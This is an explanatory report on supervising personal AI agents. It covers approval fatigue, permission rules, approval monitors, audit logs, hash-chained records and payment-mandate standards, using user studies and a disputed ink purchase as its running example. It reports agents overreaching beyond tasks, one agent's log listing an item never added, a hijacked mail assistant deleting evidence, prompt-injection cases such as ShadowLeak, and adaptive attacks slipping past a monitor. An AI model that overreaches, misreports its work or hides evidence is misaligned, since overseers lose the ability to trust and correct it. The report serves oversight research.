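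Involving users helped when the plan was good and they also took part in carrying it out. But involving them in planning did not make their trust more accurate, because they could trust a plausible plan even when it was wrong. A plan also can't include what the agent has yet to discover, so someone who approves "find the invoice and pay it" does so before seeing the invoice.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that the systems it reviewed mostly had the user inspect only the finished work. An early mistake can then ruin everything that follows, but checking after every step wastes time when nothing is wrong. The paper's model instead places checks where they would save the most time overall. In a study of 48 people, about four in five preferred these intermediate checks to checking only at the end, and tasks took roughly 14% less time.

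Minimising time is reasonable when an error only means redoing some work, but not when it could mean paying a fraudster, because a single missed check can then do more harm than years of interruptions. A product needs a separate rule for actions that carry this risk.

Checking finished work is also harder than it sounds. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that lets users edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and approve actions that can't be undone. Each study had 12 participants, all familiar with agents. Those in the first two studies worked at a large technology company.

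In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. In another task, a participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent added only two items to the cart but its log listed three, and the participant believed the log.

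The second study compared ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough, but participants' explanations also favour the list. Those who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's process had looked reasonable. In a calculation about an aquarium, for example, an agent could follow sensible steps but use an invented ticket price, which a list of assumptions would reveal.

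Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then combined the best features in a new interface and tested it against the original. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (a standardised difference of 0.85, usually considered large). These estimates are imprecise because only 12 people took part, but they are still a reason not to judge an approval screen by users' speed or confidence.

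People may also supervise an agent less closely without noticing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 people based on interviews and observation of their everyday AI use, reports that participants could describe having done this but did not necessarily recognise it while it was happening.

### Deciding once or deciding every time

Custom Rules that let an agent act without asking are a form of standing permission. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether Custom Rules protect people who don't work in software. The final sample was 113 adults in the United States.

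All participants supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent handled a morning inbox, a trip to the airport and the paperwork afterwards. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. No attacker was involved, so the agent overreached on its own.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions, let eight through and referred the other ten to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

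The group with its own rules blocked the least overreach, at 40%, compared with 60% for people who decided every action and 54% for those with the automatic reviewer. Its difference from the people who decided every action was statistically significant, but after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, its difference from the automatic reviewer group was not.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left the decision until a request arrived. They then usually agreed to it. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 had run automatically under an "allow" rule.

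The table shows how often each group approved the seven unnecessary actions when asked.

| Action outside the task | Decided every action | Had an automatic reviewer | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
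| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column leaves out people whose rule had already allowed or blocked the action. This may exaggerate the group's willingness to approve, particularly for private information, where ten of the 35 had chosen "never". But it can't explain the whole result, because the group also blocked less overreach when Yan counted everyone. People who have written rules may assume that any request they still see has already passed some kind of check, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

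The automatic reviewer referred all seven unnecessary actions to the user, and users still approved 46% of them. The request described the action neutrally and left out the reviewer's finding that it was outside the task. Better detection would not have reduced these approvals, since the reviewer had caught every unnecessary action, but giving users the reason for the interruption might have.

Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. A traveller may be glad to have an agent confirm the flight, even if they never thought to ask. It is harder to explain why so many people let the agent read their private messages for a task that didn't require them. But the money and messages were simulated, and people might be more careful with their own.

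Recruitment was also not fully random, because Yan added participants only to the group with rules, to bring its size closer to the others. The study is still better evidence about ordinary users than most, because it excluded software workers and used everyday tasks.

### Stated trust and actual behaviour

People's statements about agents are a poor guide to how they supervise them. In Li and colleagues' study, 97% of participants said they trusted AI agents and 75% felt confident they could recognise the risks, but fewer than one in ten noticed the attack. Yan's participants usually said they wanted an agent to ask first, but when it did, those with their own rules approved two-thirds of the actions they had never requested.

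People in all three of Yan's groups also reported a high degree of control, with no reliable difference between the groups; those who blocked 40% of the overreach felt about as much in control as those who blocked 60%. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* examines OpenAI's early assurance to users that "you're always in control". A person can have every opportunity to refuse and still allow most actions, so neither a button for refusing nor a user's sense of control is good evidence that the agent will do only what its user wants.

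A survey that asks whether people would let an agent read their email or pay a bill has the same limitation. Their answers may predict whether they will connect an account, but won't predict whether they will read the fifteenth approval request in a week.

### What usage records add

Companies can see how people behave over months, which experiments lasting 11 or 20 minutes can't show. Most of the published records come from programmers, who were the first to use agents heavily.

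Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't prove that people click without reading, though it is often taken as proof. Most of a coding agent's requests are probably legitimate, and Hossain's volunteers approved between 86% and 92% of legitimate requests even when they knew that half of all requests were harmful. To measure carelessness, researchers would need to know how many of the approved requests were harmful.

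Programmers supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data, new users let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when they see a problem.

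*Let the Agent Do It?* offers a less flattering explanation, which is that users may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver work. The researchers warn makers against treating repeated approval as evidence of what the user wants in future. Both explanations could be right, for different people or for the same person on different days. An agent that learns its user's preferences from past clicks could therefore treat approvals given out of tiredness as a sign of trust.

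Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reported incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Some users had turned on a mode that allowed every action because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports don't include sessions in which automatic approval caused no trouble, so nobody can calculate its risk from them.

Perplexity's December 2025 study of its Comet browser classified 55% of requests to the browser's agent as personal, 30% as professional and 16% as educational. The study shows that people already delegate personal tasks on a large scale, but it did not record how they supervised the agent's work.

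### From programmers to everyone else

Fatigue is the finding most likely to carry over to personal agents, because it doesn't depend on programming skill and researchers observed it long before agents existed, in studies of cookie notices, phone permissions and browser warnings. Michael and Roesner note that people often grant too many permissions when prompts overwhelm them. A personal agent may tire its user more slowly, since booking a dinner produces fewer prompts than rewriting a program, but the prompts may continue for years.

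Programmers' success with loose supervision is less likely to carry over to people whose agents act in their email and other accounts. Programmers can read the commands they approve, run tests on the result and usually restore an earlier version of their files. Most people can't take back a message that has already reached their employer. Experienced programmers can let an agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong because they know what to look for and can usually undo its mistakes. Someone whose agent works in their mailbox overnight may not be able to recognize a mistake or undo it.

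The small studies of oversight have similar limits. *Looks Fine to Me* followed its interviews with a controlled experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants already knew how agents work. If such people miss an invented ticket price, people who know less about agents will probably miss it too. But knowing the subject can help more than knowing the software, so a parent who visits the aquarium every month might spot the price at once.

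### Fewer requests

The most direct remedy for fatigue is to ask users only about actions that matter. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) takes this approach in a system for running scientific computations. By default, its agents can read anything relevant and change files within the user's own project without asking. They need approval for riskier changes elsewhere. They also need approval every time they submit a large computation, even if the user has turned off routine confirmations.

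A personal agent could follow the same principle, for example by sorting mail freely, asking before writing to someone new, and always asking before spending money. OpenAI's read-only rule for dots with no assigned task is one version of this principle.

Several steps that each look harmless can together cause harm. In the auditor example, copying invoice rows into a file would look routine, and sending a report to an approved recipient would look almost as safe. Reading can be dangerous too, as ShadowLeak showed. A system that ranks each action separately will sometimes not ask the user for approval when asking would have helped.

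Agent makers can also reuse a user's earlier answer. "Always allow" is the simplest way, but it can turn one reasonable decision into a very broad permission. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents ConLeash, a system that reuses an approval only within specified limits. For instance, permission to save a file in one folder need not cover the rest of the computer. The researchers tried ConLeash with 16 people, enough to find problems with the design but too few to measure how well it protects users.

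### Automatic review

Software can block some actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested this with the monitor behind their approval screen. The monitor tracked the source of each file's contents and blocked any action that broke the user's instructions or that it could not assess.

The monitor was tested with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Without it, harmful actions went ahead in 52 of 120 attacked runs with Llama and 58 of 120 with Qwen3. With the monitor, those numbers fell to 6 and 7, and each model completed only four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs.

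The monitor saw every step and had user instructions clear enough to check, advantages that a product might lack. When the researchers hid some of the records, the monitor blocked many actions because it couldn't assess them, and the agent completed only 77% of legitimate runs. A personal agent works across services owned by many companies, so its monitor is likely to have similar gaps in its records. An adaptive set of attacks, fixed before the test, doubled the harmful actions that got through with the first model, from 6 to 12.

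Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should block clear violations and that people should see only the uncertain cases, with a statement of what was missing. This would reduce the number of approval requests, but each one would be harder to judge. Users would also depend on the monitor's account of what had happened, and a confident mistake in that account could mislead them.

Rules written in plain language need software that recognises when they apply. Yan built a tool that used an AI model to sort agents' abilities into categories such as spending and deleting. On a test set with many ambiguous and high-stakes examples, a rule of "never" failed to stop 14% of the abilities it should have covered. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but raised the rate of unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. An instruction never to spend money therefore works only when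 the software recognises a purchase, though the user may reasonably assume that it always works.

### Undo

If users can reverse an action, they don't have to judge it correctly in advance. This helps because people are often better at recognising a bad result than at predicting one from a short description. An agent can leave a reply in the drafts folder for an hour before sending it, or move messages to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, which could have saved Summer Yue's emails.

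A product could remove nearly all approval requests by asking only before irreversible actions, if such actions are rare for personal agents. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that only 0.8% of the actions taken by agents using its models appeared irreversible. About half of the activity in its data was software engineering, where earlier versions of files are usually available. Email and shopping probably involve a larger share of irreversible actions.

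An action can also look reversible when its effect isn't. The agent in the ShadowLeak attack only opened a web page, but closing the page would not have retrieved the user's stolen address. Undo does little against the theft of information. It works best for mistakes such as a badly sorted inbox, and it only helps if the user notices them in time.

*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that makers design agents to look for another way to do a task when a user denies permission. This is useful if the user objected to the method, but not if they objected to the result. For example, if a user refuses to let an agent email a document, the agent might share a link to it instead. To honour the refusal, the software would have to recognise that both actions give the same person the same information.

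## Activity logs, audit trails and what makers disclose

Someone who finds an unexpected charge on their card will want to know whether their agent caused it, and why. An activity log can show them which steps the agent took. In a dispute with a shop or the agent's maker, they need an audit trail, which other people can check. Most of the records needed for an audit trail are on the maker's computers. Makers also disclose little about how they test their agents. At the end of 2025, they had published no internal safety test results for 25 of 30 prominent agents.

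### One disputed purchase

Suppose a user asks their agent to reorder printer ink for less than $40, and a week later finds that it bought a multipack for $118. The shop says the order came from the user's signed-in account. The agent's maker says the user had allowed the agent to buy things.

The user may have mentioned in an earlier conversation that they wanted to stock up. The shop may have advertised one price and charged another. The agent may have clicked the wrong option, or a seller may have planted instructions in the product description. Each explanation would put the fault in a different place, and telling them apart requires different records.

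| Record | What the user has | What the maker has | What the shop has |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The conversation | The conversation | Nothing |
| The permission in force | Today's settings, and perhaps not last week's | Past settings and approvals, if it keeps them | Nothing |
| The content the agent read | Emails still in the mailbox | Everything, if it keeps it | Its own pages, if it saves old versions |
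| The action the agent sent | A step in the activity log | The exact action | The order as it arrived |
| The shop's reply | A confirmation email | The page the agent received | Its own order record |
| The model version | Often nothing | The version | Nothing |
| The time | The time of the email and the charge | The time of every step | The time of the visit and the order |

The table assumes that the maker runs the agent on its own servers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains why the records divide this way. The company operating an agent generally has access to everything the agent produces, while a shop knows only about the requests that reach it. The company could also keep everything the agent receives, but may choose not to, to respect users' privacy.

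A shop may not know that an agent placed an order. Staufer, Feng and colleagues found in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that six of the 30 agents they reviewed looked to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only seven had published stable technical details that a site could use to recognise them.

The content the agent read is the hardest to recover later. If a planted instruction caused the purchase, the proof is the product page as it looked at that moment, and the seller may have edited it since. An investigator might also want the model version, to run the same model on the same page. Models don't always respond the same way twice, so repeated runs could show how likely the mistake was but not prove what happened the first time.

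### What dots and their rivals show

OpenAI gave dots an Activity view on 2 December 2026. Xcelcor, which checked OpenAI's help pages the next day, says the view lists what a dot is doing and has done, and that the user can select a task to see each step. Xcelcor recommends checking it once a week. That should be often enough to return an unwanted purchase, but too late to stop an email the dot has already sent.

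The user could see from a list of steps that the dot had opened the shop's site and ordered a multipack. To find out why, they would also need the text of the page and the rules in force at the time. The shop would have to trust either OpenAI's copy of the record or a screenshot from the customer who wants the refund.

The "complete audit trail" that Meta promised for Muse would have to include what Muse read and what its user had permitted, and someone outside Meta would need a way to check that nobody had altered it. Meta's promise alone doesn't establish any of this. Gemini Spark also runs on Google's servers, so Google, like Meta and OpenAI, can record every step and decide how much of that record to show.

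Users install OpenClaw themselves, so they can keep as full a record as they like without depending on a company to release it. But a user could edit the record before showing it to a shop. An agent with control of the computer could also delete it, as the hijacked mail assistant deleted the evidence in the experiment by Li, Dai and colleagues. If the user's copy of OpenClaw relies on a model in the cloud, the model's provider also receives some information about the agent's activity, though not necessarily what happened on the shop's site.

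Ten of the 30 agents in the 2025 Index showed users detailed records of their actions along with the model's reasoning. Another six showed a summary of the reasoning without details of the tools the agent had used. For many of the business products, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public documents whether a customer could monitor individual runs.

### Memory as part of the record

Sometimes the cause of an action is months old. The agent in the ink example may have stored a note that its user prefers to buy in bulk. That note could have come from something the user said, the model's guess, or a false statement on a web page. The steps taken on the day of the purchase might not show which source it was.

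According to OpenAI's help page, a dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and learns how its owner likes to work. Owners currently can't view or delete individual dot memories. Turning off ChatGPT's Memory setting stops ChatGPT and the dot from sharing memories but doesn't delete what the dot already has, according to Xcelcor.

ChatGPT's own memory is easier to inspect. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes how users can review, change or remove remembered information, which may come from past chats, files or connected applications such as Gmail. But Caswell (2026) reported in June, in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, that a newer version called Dreaming was building profiles that included things people had never typed, and that OpenAI admitted users couldn't see everything in them.

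Makers can give users more control over what an agent records. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes a memory feature for Codex, the company's coding agent. The feature saves information drawn from the screen as text files on the user's computer, where the user can search, edit or delete them.

Editable memories are good for privacy but can weaken the evidence of why an agent acted. A user who deletes the note about buying in bulk also deletes the explanation for the $118 order. A product could erase the memory but record the date of the deletion, so that an investigator would at least know something was missing.

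### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

Asking the agent why it bought the multipack is the easiest way to investigate the ink purchase, but the model writes its answer afterwards from whatever text it still has available. That text may no longer include the product page, and the answer will probably sound reasonable whether or not it matches what happened.

Agents have misreported their work even when nobody was attacking them. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one agent's log listed a food item that the agent had never added to the order. A hijacked agent's log might be even less reliable.

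The reasoning that some products display is somewhat better evidence, because the model produces it before acting, but it may still leave out what determined the action. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites a concern that agents may generate thousands of words of reasoning for each action, more than a person could realistically check.

A log is more trustworthy when ordinary software writes it rather than the model. The Frontier Model Forum points out that all of an agent's actions pass through the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, which makes the harness a natural place for logging. A log written there would record the items the agent actually added to a cart, even if the model's own summary listed different ones.

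Even an accurate log is useful only if its reader can interpret it. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved some harmful requests even though they could see the agent's earlier steps. Investigating a disputed purchase is easier than searching a log for unknown problems, because the investigator already knows that something went wrong and can work backwards from the charge.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

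Chan and colleagues proposed three ways to give people more information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. An agent identifier would accompany an agent's requests and tell the shop that it was dealing with an agent, and perhaps which one. Real-time monitoring would examine the agent's activity as it happened, so it might have stopped the ink order before the shop received it. An activity log would help people work out the cause later. (Their activity log is a record for investigators as well as users, so it is closer to what this account calls an audit trail.)

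These measures complement each other. A shop can use an identifier to find out whom to ask, but that is of little use if the maker has kept no records. The maker's log likewise won't help a shop that doesn't know an agent was involved.

The three measures are harder to apply when nobody runs the agent centrally. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power could help oversee large deployments of such agents. That oversight would do little about a single copy of OpenClaw on someone's laptop. Agents can also create further agents to do part of a task, and in 2024 the researchers knew of no reliable method for detecting this. A log that covered only the main agent could therefore omit a step that caused harm.

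Some harms don't appear in any single user's log. Chan and colleagues warn that agents could subtly favour their developers, as some online platforms favour their own products. If a shopping agent slightly preferred its maker's business partners, each purchase would look sensible. Someone would have to compare thousands of purchases by different people to find the pattern, which would require far more access to private data than settling one dispute does.

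*Governing AI Agents* points out that software, unlike human agents, can record its own work automatically. In that respect, an AI agent could be easier to hold to account than a human assistant who forgets or conceals what they did. The paper also predicts that consumers are unlikely to entrust agents with consequential activities unless they can see what the agents do. That prediction now looks doubtful, because people already delegate many personal tasks to agents, and OpenAI sold dots for two months before adding the Activity view. Makers may have less commercial reason to provide good records than the paper assumes.

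### Making a record hard to alter

Whoever controls an ordinary log can change it, and in a dispute about an agent, one of the parties often controls the log. Cryptographic hashes can make changes detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and it changes unpredictably if anyone alters the data.

In a hash chain, each log entry's fingerprint depends on both the entry and the fingerprint before it. The fingerprint of the *i*-th entry, *eᵢ*, is *hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*), where *H* is the hash function. Altering the twelfth entry therefore changes its fingerprint and every later one.

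The maker could still alter an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain. To rule this out, it has to regularly give the latest fingerprint to someone else, such as the user or an independent service. A rewritten log would no longer match that fingerprint, and sharing it reveals almost nothing about the log's contents. The maker can also digitally sign each entry so that others can verify who produced it.

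These methods protect a record only once it exists. If the software never saved the product page, or saved the agent's false description of it, the chain preserves that omission or error. The maker can also rewrite any entries it has added since it last shared a fingerprint.

Staufer and colleagues found that, of the 30 products they studied, only ChatGPT agent signed its web requests, so that a site could check them against a key OpenAI had published. A shop that kept a signed request could later show that it came from OpenAI's agent, but not what the user had asked for. Signed payment mandates try to solve that problem.

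In the ink example, the strongest evidence would be matching records kept by different companies. If the maker's log and the shop's order both show one multipack at $118, neither company is likely to have invented those details. The remaining dispute would be about what the user requested and what the agent read, and the shop has little evidence of either to compare with the maker's account.

### What a full record would copy

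The record that would best explain how an agent was hijacked is also the most invasive, because proving what the agent read requires keeping the emails and web pages themselves. For an always-on agent, that could mean a second copy of much of the user's mailbox and browsing. Many of those emails come from friends, doctors or colleagues who never agreed to let the agent's maker store them.

Such a copy would be valuable to thieves, and makers haven't always protected similar data well. Constantin (2026) reported in The Next Web article *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* that ChatGPT's Computer History feature recorded clicks, keystrokes and switches between applications on a Mac, and stored the resulting memory files unencrypted. Malicious software that could open those files wouldn't need a key to read them. OpenAI did not offer the feature in the UK or the European Economic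 Area.

Records can also be used to train models. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI's model-improvement setting on personal plans covers the actions a dot takes and data from connected applications. Users who don't want this have to turn the setting off.

Makers can monitor an agent without keeping all the data it handles. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI previewed in August 2026. The system looks for risky activity by business customers whose data OpenAI discards immediately after processing. This monitoring may stop some harm as it happens, but discarding the data leaves less evidence for later disputes. The Frontier Model Forum lists privacy-preserving monitoring among the industry's unsolved problems, particularly for agents that run long tasks with the help of other agents.

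For some disputes, a maker could keep fingerprints of what the agent read and leave the content with the user. If an email caused the ink order, the user could produce it from their mailbox, and the matching fingerprint would prove that the agent had read that exact text. The maker would need to mix a secret random value into each fingerprint, because otherwise someone could identify a short message by guessing its contents. The method works less well for web pages, because if the seller has changed the product description, the fingerprint can show that the text is different but can't restore the original.

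A maker could also keep more detailed records of some actions than others. It might save the full page and the exact permission for each purchase, delete them once the refund period has passed, and keep only a line or two about sorting newsletters. This would settle most disputes about money with only a modest loss of privacy. It would be less useful against slow thefts of information, because nobody knows at the time which newsletter contains an attack.

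### What the makers of 30 agents disclosed

Most people choose an agent before they have any logs to check, so they depend on what its maker has published about it. The AI Agent Index reviews these disclosures. The first edition came out in 2024, and the 2025 edition describes 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Twelve are chat applications, five are browser agents and 13 are tools for automating business tasks.

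The researchers began with 95 candidate agents that language models helped them find. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, change things in the outside world and handle varied tasks. It also had to be available to the public and usable without programming skills, and it needed some sign of importance, such as at least 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

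Seven experts looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, and at least one other person reviewed every answer. The experts used only public information and did not test the agents, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% replied, with substantive comments on four of the 30 agents.

They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). Eight of the 45 questions concerned safety matters such as sandboxing, safety evaluations and known incidents, and 135 of the 240 entries for those questions (56%) were empty. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight. Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information on one.

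| What the public could find | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A safety or trust framework from the developer | 15 |
| A programme for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| Sandboxing or a virtual machine | 9 |
| Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Defences against prompt injection, in consumer products | 7 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| Documented testing by an outside party | 3 |

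Claude, ChatGPT and Codex were the three agents with documented outside testing. Staufer and colleagues also list four agents with a safety report about the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One of the paper's case studies counts only two. Such reports matter because a safety test of the model alone may not cover what happens once it has a browser and its user's accounts. Comet, which could work with less supervision than most of the other agents, had no published safety evaluation of its own, although Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection.

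Makers of business tools tended to cite security certifications. These can show that a company handles data carefully, but not how often a hostile email could take control of its agent.

The Index counts products, so these figures cover fewer companies than agents. OpenAI alone has five agents on the list, and the four agent-specific reports come from three companies. An empty entry doesn't prove that a company did no testing, since it may have kept the results private. An agent gets credit for disclosure even when the results are bad. The public learned that attacks on early versions of Operator and Claude for Chrome often succeeded from figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published. Companies that publish nothing avoid that kind of bad publicity, which gives makers a reason not to disclose their results.

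None of the always-on agents from OpenAI, Meta and Google existed when the researchers finished collecting data, and OpenClaw isn't on the list either. Disclosure has since improved in at least one way, because OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes attack tests on dots. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four outside organisations, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The assessors work on site, under rules about conflicts of interest and publication. Their work could give the public better evidence about the models behind dots, but it isn't designed to check whether a dot's Activity view includes everything the dot did.

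## Technical standards and legal rules for agents' actions

A shop that receives an order from an agent has to decide within seconds whether to accept it. The shop would benefit from knowing which agent sent the order, on whose authority it is acting, what it is trying to do and what its user agreed to. Older internet standards cover some of this, but most of the standards designed for agents are drafts or voluntary specifications from companies and open projects.

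The law is unsettled too. In August 2026, a US appeals court sided with Perplexity in a dispute with Amazon over Perplexity's shopping agent, but did not decide whether a user's consent is enough when a website objects.

### What agents and websites would have to agree on

| What the service needs to know | Leading specification | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | Web Bot Auth | Draft, built on a published standard for signing web requests |
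| Whose authority does it have, and for what? | OAuth, and the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) | OAuth is a published standard; MCP is a published open specification; extensions for agents are drafts |
| What does it want to do? | MCP's descriptions of tools | Published open specification; a version for web pages, WebMCP, is a draft |
| What did the user agree to? | Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Open specification that Google published in 2025, with several rivals |

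Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to ask particular programs to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, and a site can list only programs that identify themselves by name. Manic (2026) explains in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Amazon couldn't use the file against Meta's agent, Muse, because Muse didn't identify itself by name.

Web Bot Auth would replace the name an agent announces to websites with a signature, like the ones ChatGPT agent put on its web requests in 2025. The agent's maker signs each request with a private key, so another program can't impersonate the agent.

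OAuth, the standard behind many connectors, handles permissions. A 2020 addition lets an access token identify both the user and the program acting for them, so a mail provider could see that an agent was sending a message on Maria's behalf. A 2023 addition allows very narrow permissions, such as paying one named recipient a fixed amount. Both additions are published standards, but they help only if the mail provider or bank supports them.

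MCP, which Anthropic released in 2024, is a common way to build connectors. Its authorisation rules, which are based on OAuth, require a connector to reject any token issued for a different service and forbid it from passing the user's token to another service. This makes it harder for a malicious connector to use access meant for another service. However, the rules are optional. A valid token for sending mail also doesn't show that the user wanted a particular message sent.

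MCP also has a standard way to describe actions. Each tool has a name, a description and a list of the inputs it needs, and its provider can label it as read-only or destructive. Reliable labels would make it easier to enforce a rule such as "never spend money". But a dishonest provider could label a purchase as harmless, so developers following the specification should rely only on labels from providers they trust.

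### One purchase under a signed mandate

Google published AP2 in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal. An AP2 mandate is a digitally signed record of consent. The signer's software computes a signature *s* = Sign(*k*, *m*) from the mandate *m* and a private key *k*. Anyone with the matching public key can check *s* against *m*, and the check fails if even one character of the mandate has changed.

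Take the user who wanted printer ink for less than $40 and ended up with a $118 multipack. Under the version of AP2 that Google published in 2025, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The agent turns the request into an intent mandate that specifies the goods, the price limit and an expiry date. The user checks it and signs it on their own device.
2. The agent looks for ink while the user is away, and presents the intent mandate to a shop.
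3. The shop prepares a cart mandate listing the exact items and the total price. By signing it, the shop commits itself to that offer.
4. The agent completes the purchase under the authority of the intent mandate. If the user were present, they would sign the cart itself.
5. A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

Software could reject the $118 multipack by comparing its price with the limit. If a dispute followed, the shop would have proof of what the user had signed.

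The signatures can't prove that nobody misled the agent. Suppose a seller plants an instruction in a product description, and the agent buys a $39 cartridge that doesn't fit the user's printer. The price is under the limit, the goods are ink and every signature is valid. Checking the signatures would not reveal the attack, because it happened while the agent was choosing what to buy.

An attacker might also influence the mandate before the user signs it, because the agent drafts the text and may already have read untrusted content. The user's review offers some protection, but people approve many harmful requests, and a signature turns even a careless approval into strong evidence that the user agreed. Asking the user to sign the final cart would catch more mistakes, but the user would have to wait for the agent to find the product.

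Rival schemes focus more on controlling the payment. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, also from September 2025, can give a shop a payment token that works only at that shop and only up to a set amount. A $40 cap would have stopped the multipack purchase without proving what the user had asked for. Mastercard's Agent Pay links payment tokens to particular agents, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps shops distinguish approved agents from malicious bots. Coinbase's x402 lets programs pay websites in cryptocurrency. Mistaken cryptocurrency payments are usually much harder to reverse than card payments.

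These schemes only partly overlap, so a shop could use a signed mandate as evidence and a capped token to limit losses. A small shop might still have to support several systems to serve customers who use different agents.

### Published standards and drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's technical standards, including OAuth, the two additions described above and the method of signing requests that Web Bot Auth uses. An IETF working group formed in 2025 is developing Web Bot Auth itself. Several other draft proposals would extend OAuth for agents. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews them, so a draft's existence is weak evidence that companies agree with it.

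The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published version 2.0 of its Verifiable Credentials standard in May 2025. The standard defines a format for signed statements, and AP2 builds on the same idea. WebMCP, which would let a web page offer an agent actions such as "add to basket" directly, comes from a W3C community group. Such groups can publish reports without the wider review that a W3C standard needs.

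The OpenID Foundation maintains a standard that many websites use to let people sign in with an account from another company. In an October 2025 white paper, it concluded that existing standards work reasonably well for agents inside one organisation, but less well for agents that cross company boundaries, run for a long time or delegate to other agents. A personal agent that monitors a mailbox and buys things from shops routinely crosses company boundaries and runs for a long time, and it may also delegate to other agents.

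In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is examining how existing identity standards could apply to agents. On 5 February, it published a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026). Twelve days later, it launched a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), a separate consultation on agent security was open until 9 March.

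The identity paper proposes a project rather than a standard. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that NIST plans a demonstration using commercially available technology, which would lead to a practical guide for businesses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the identity paper drew more than 600 formal responses and that NIST scheduled a public session on its next steps for 10 November. The guide may help an employer control agents on its own systems, but it is less likely to help someone whose agent signs in to a shop, because neither the user nor the agent's maker controls what the shop supports.

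The hardest technical problem is delegation through several agents. NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, which summarises a post by the identity company WorkOS, describes it as unresolved. An OAuth token can already list a chain of programs, but under the 2020 standard, a service considers only the user and the program making the request when it decides on access. If the first agent passes on a hostile instruction, the last one can still present a valid token.

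### Why companies disagree about access

An agent is easier to block when its maker identifies it honestly. In August 2025, Amazon changed its robots.txt file to turn away programs from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. An agent that looks like an ordinary Chrome browser can keep shopping until the site detects it some other way. An identification standard therefore needs to offer makers something in return, such as reliable access, or many will have little reason to adopt it.

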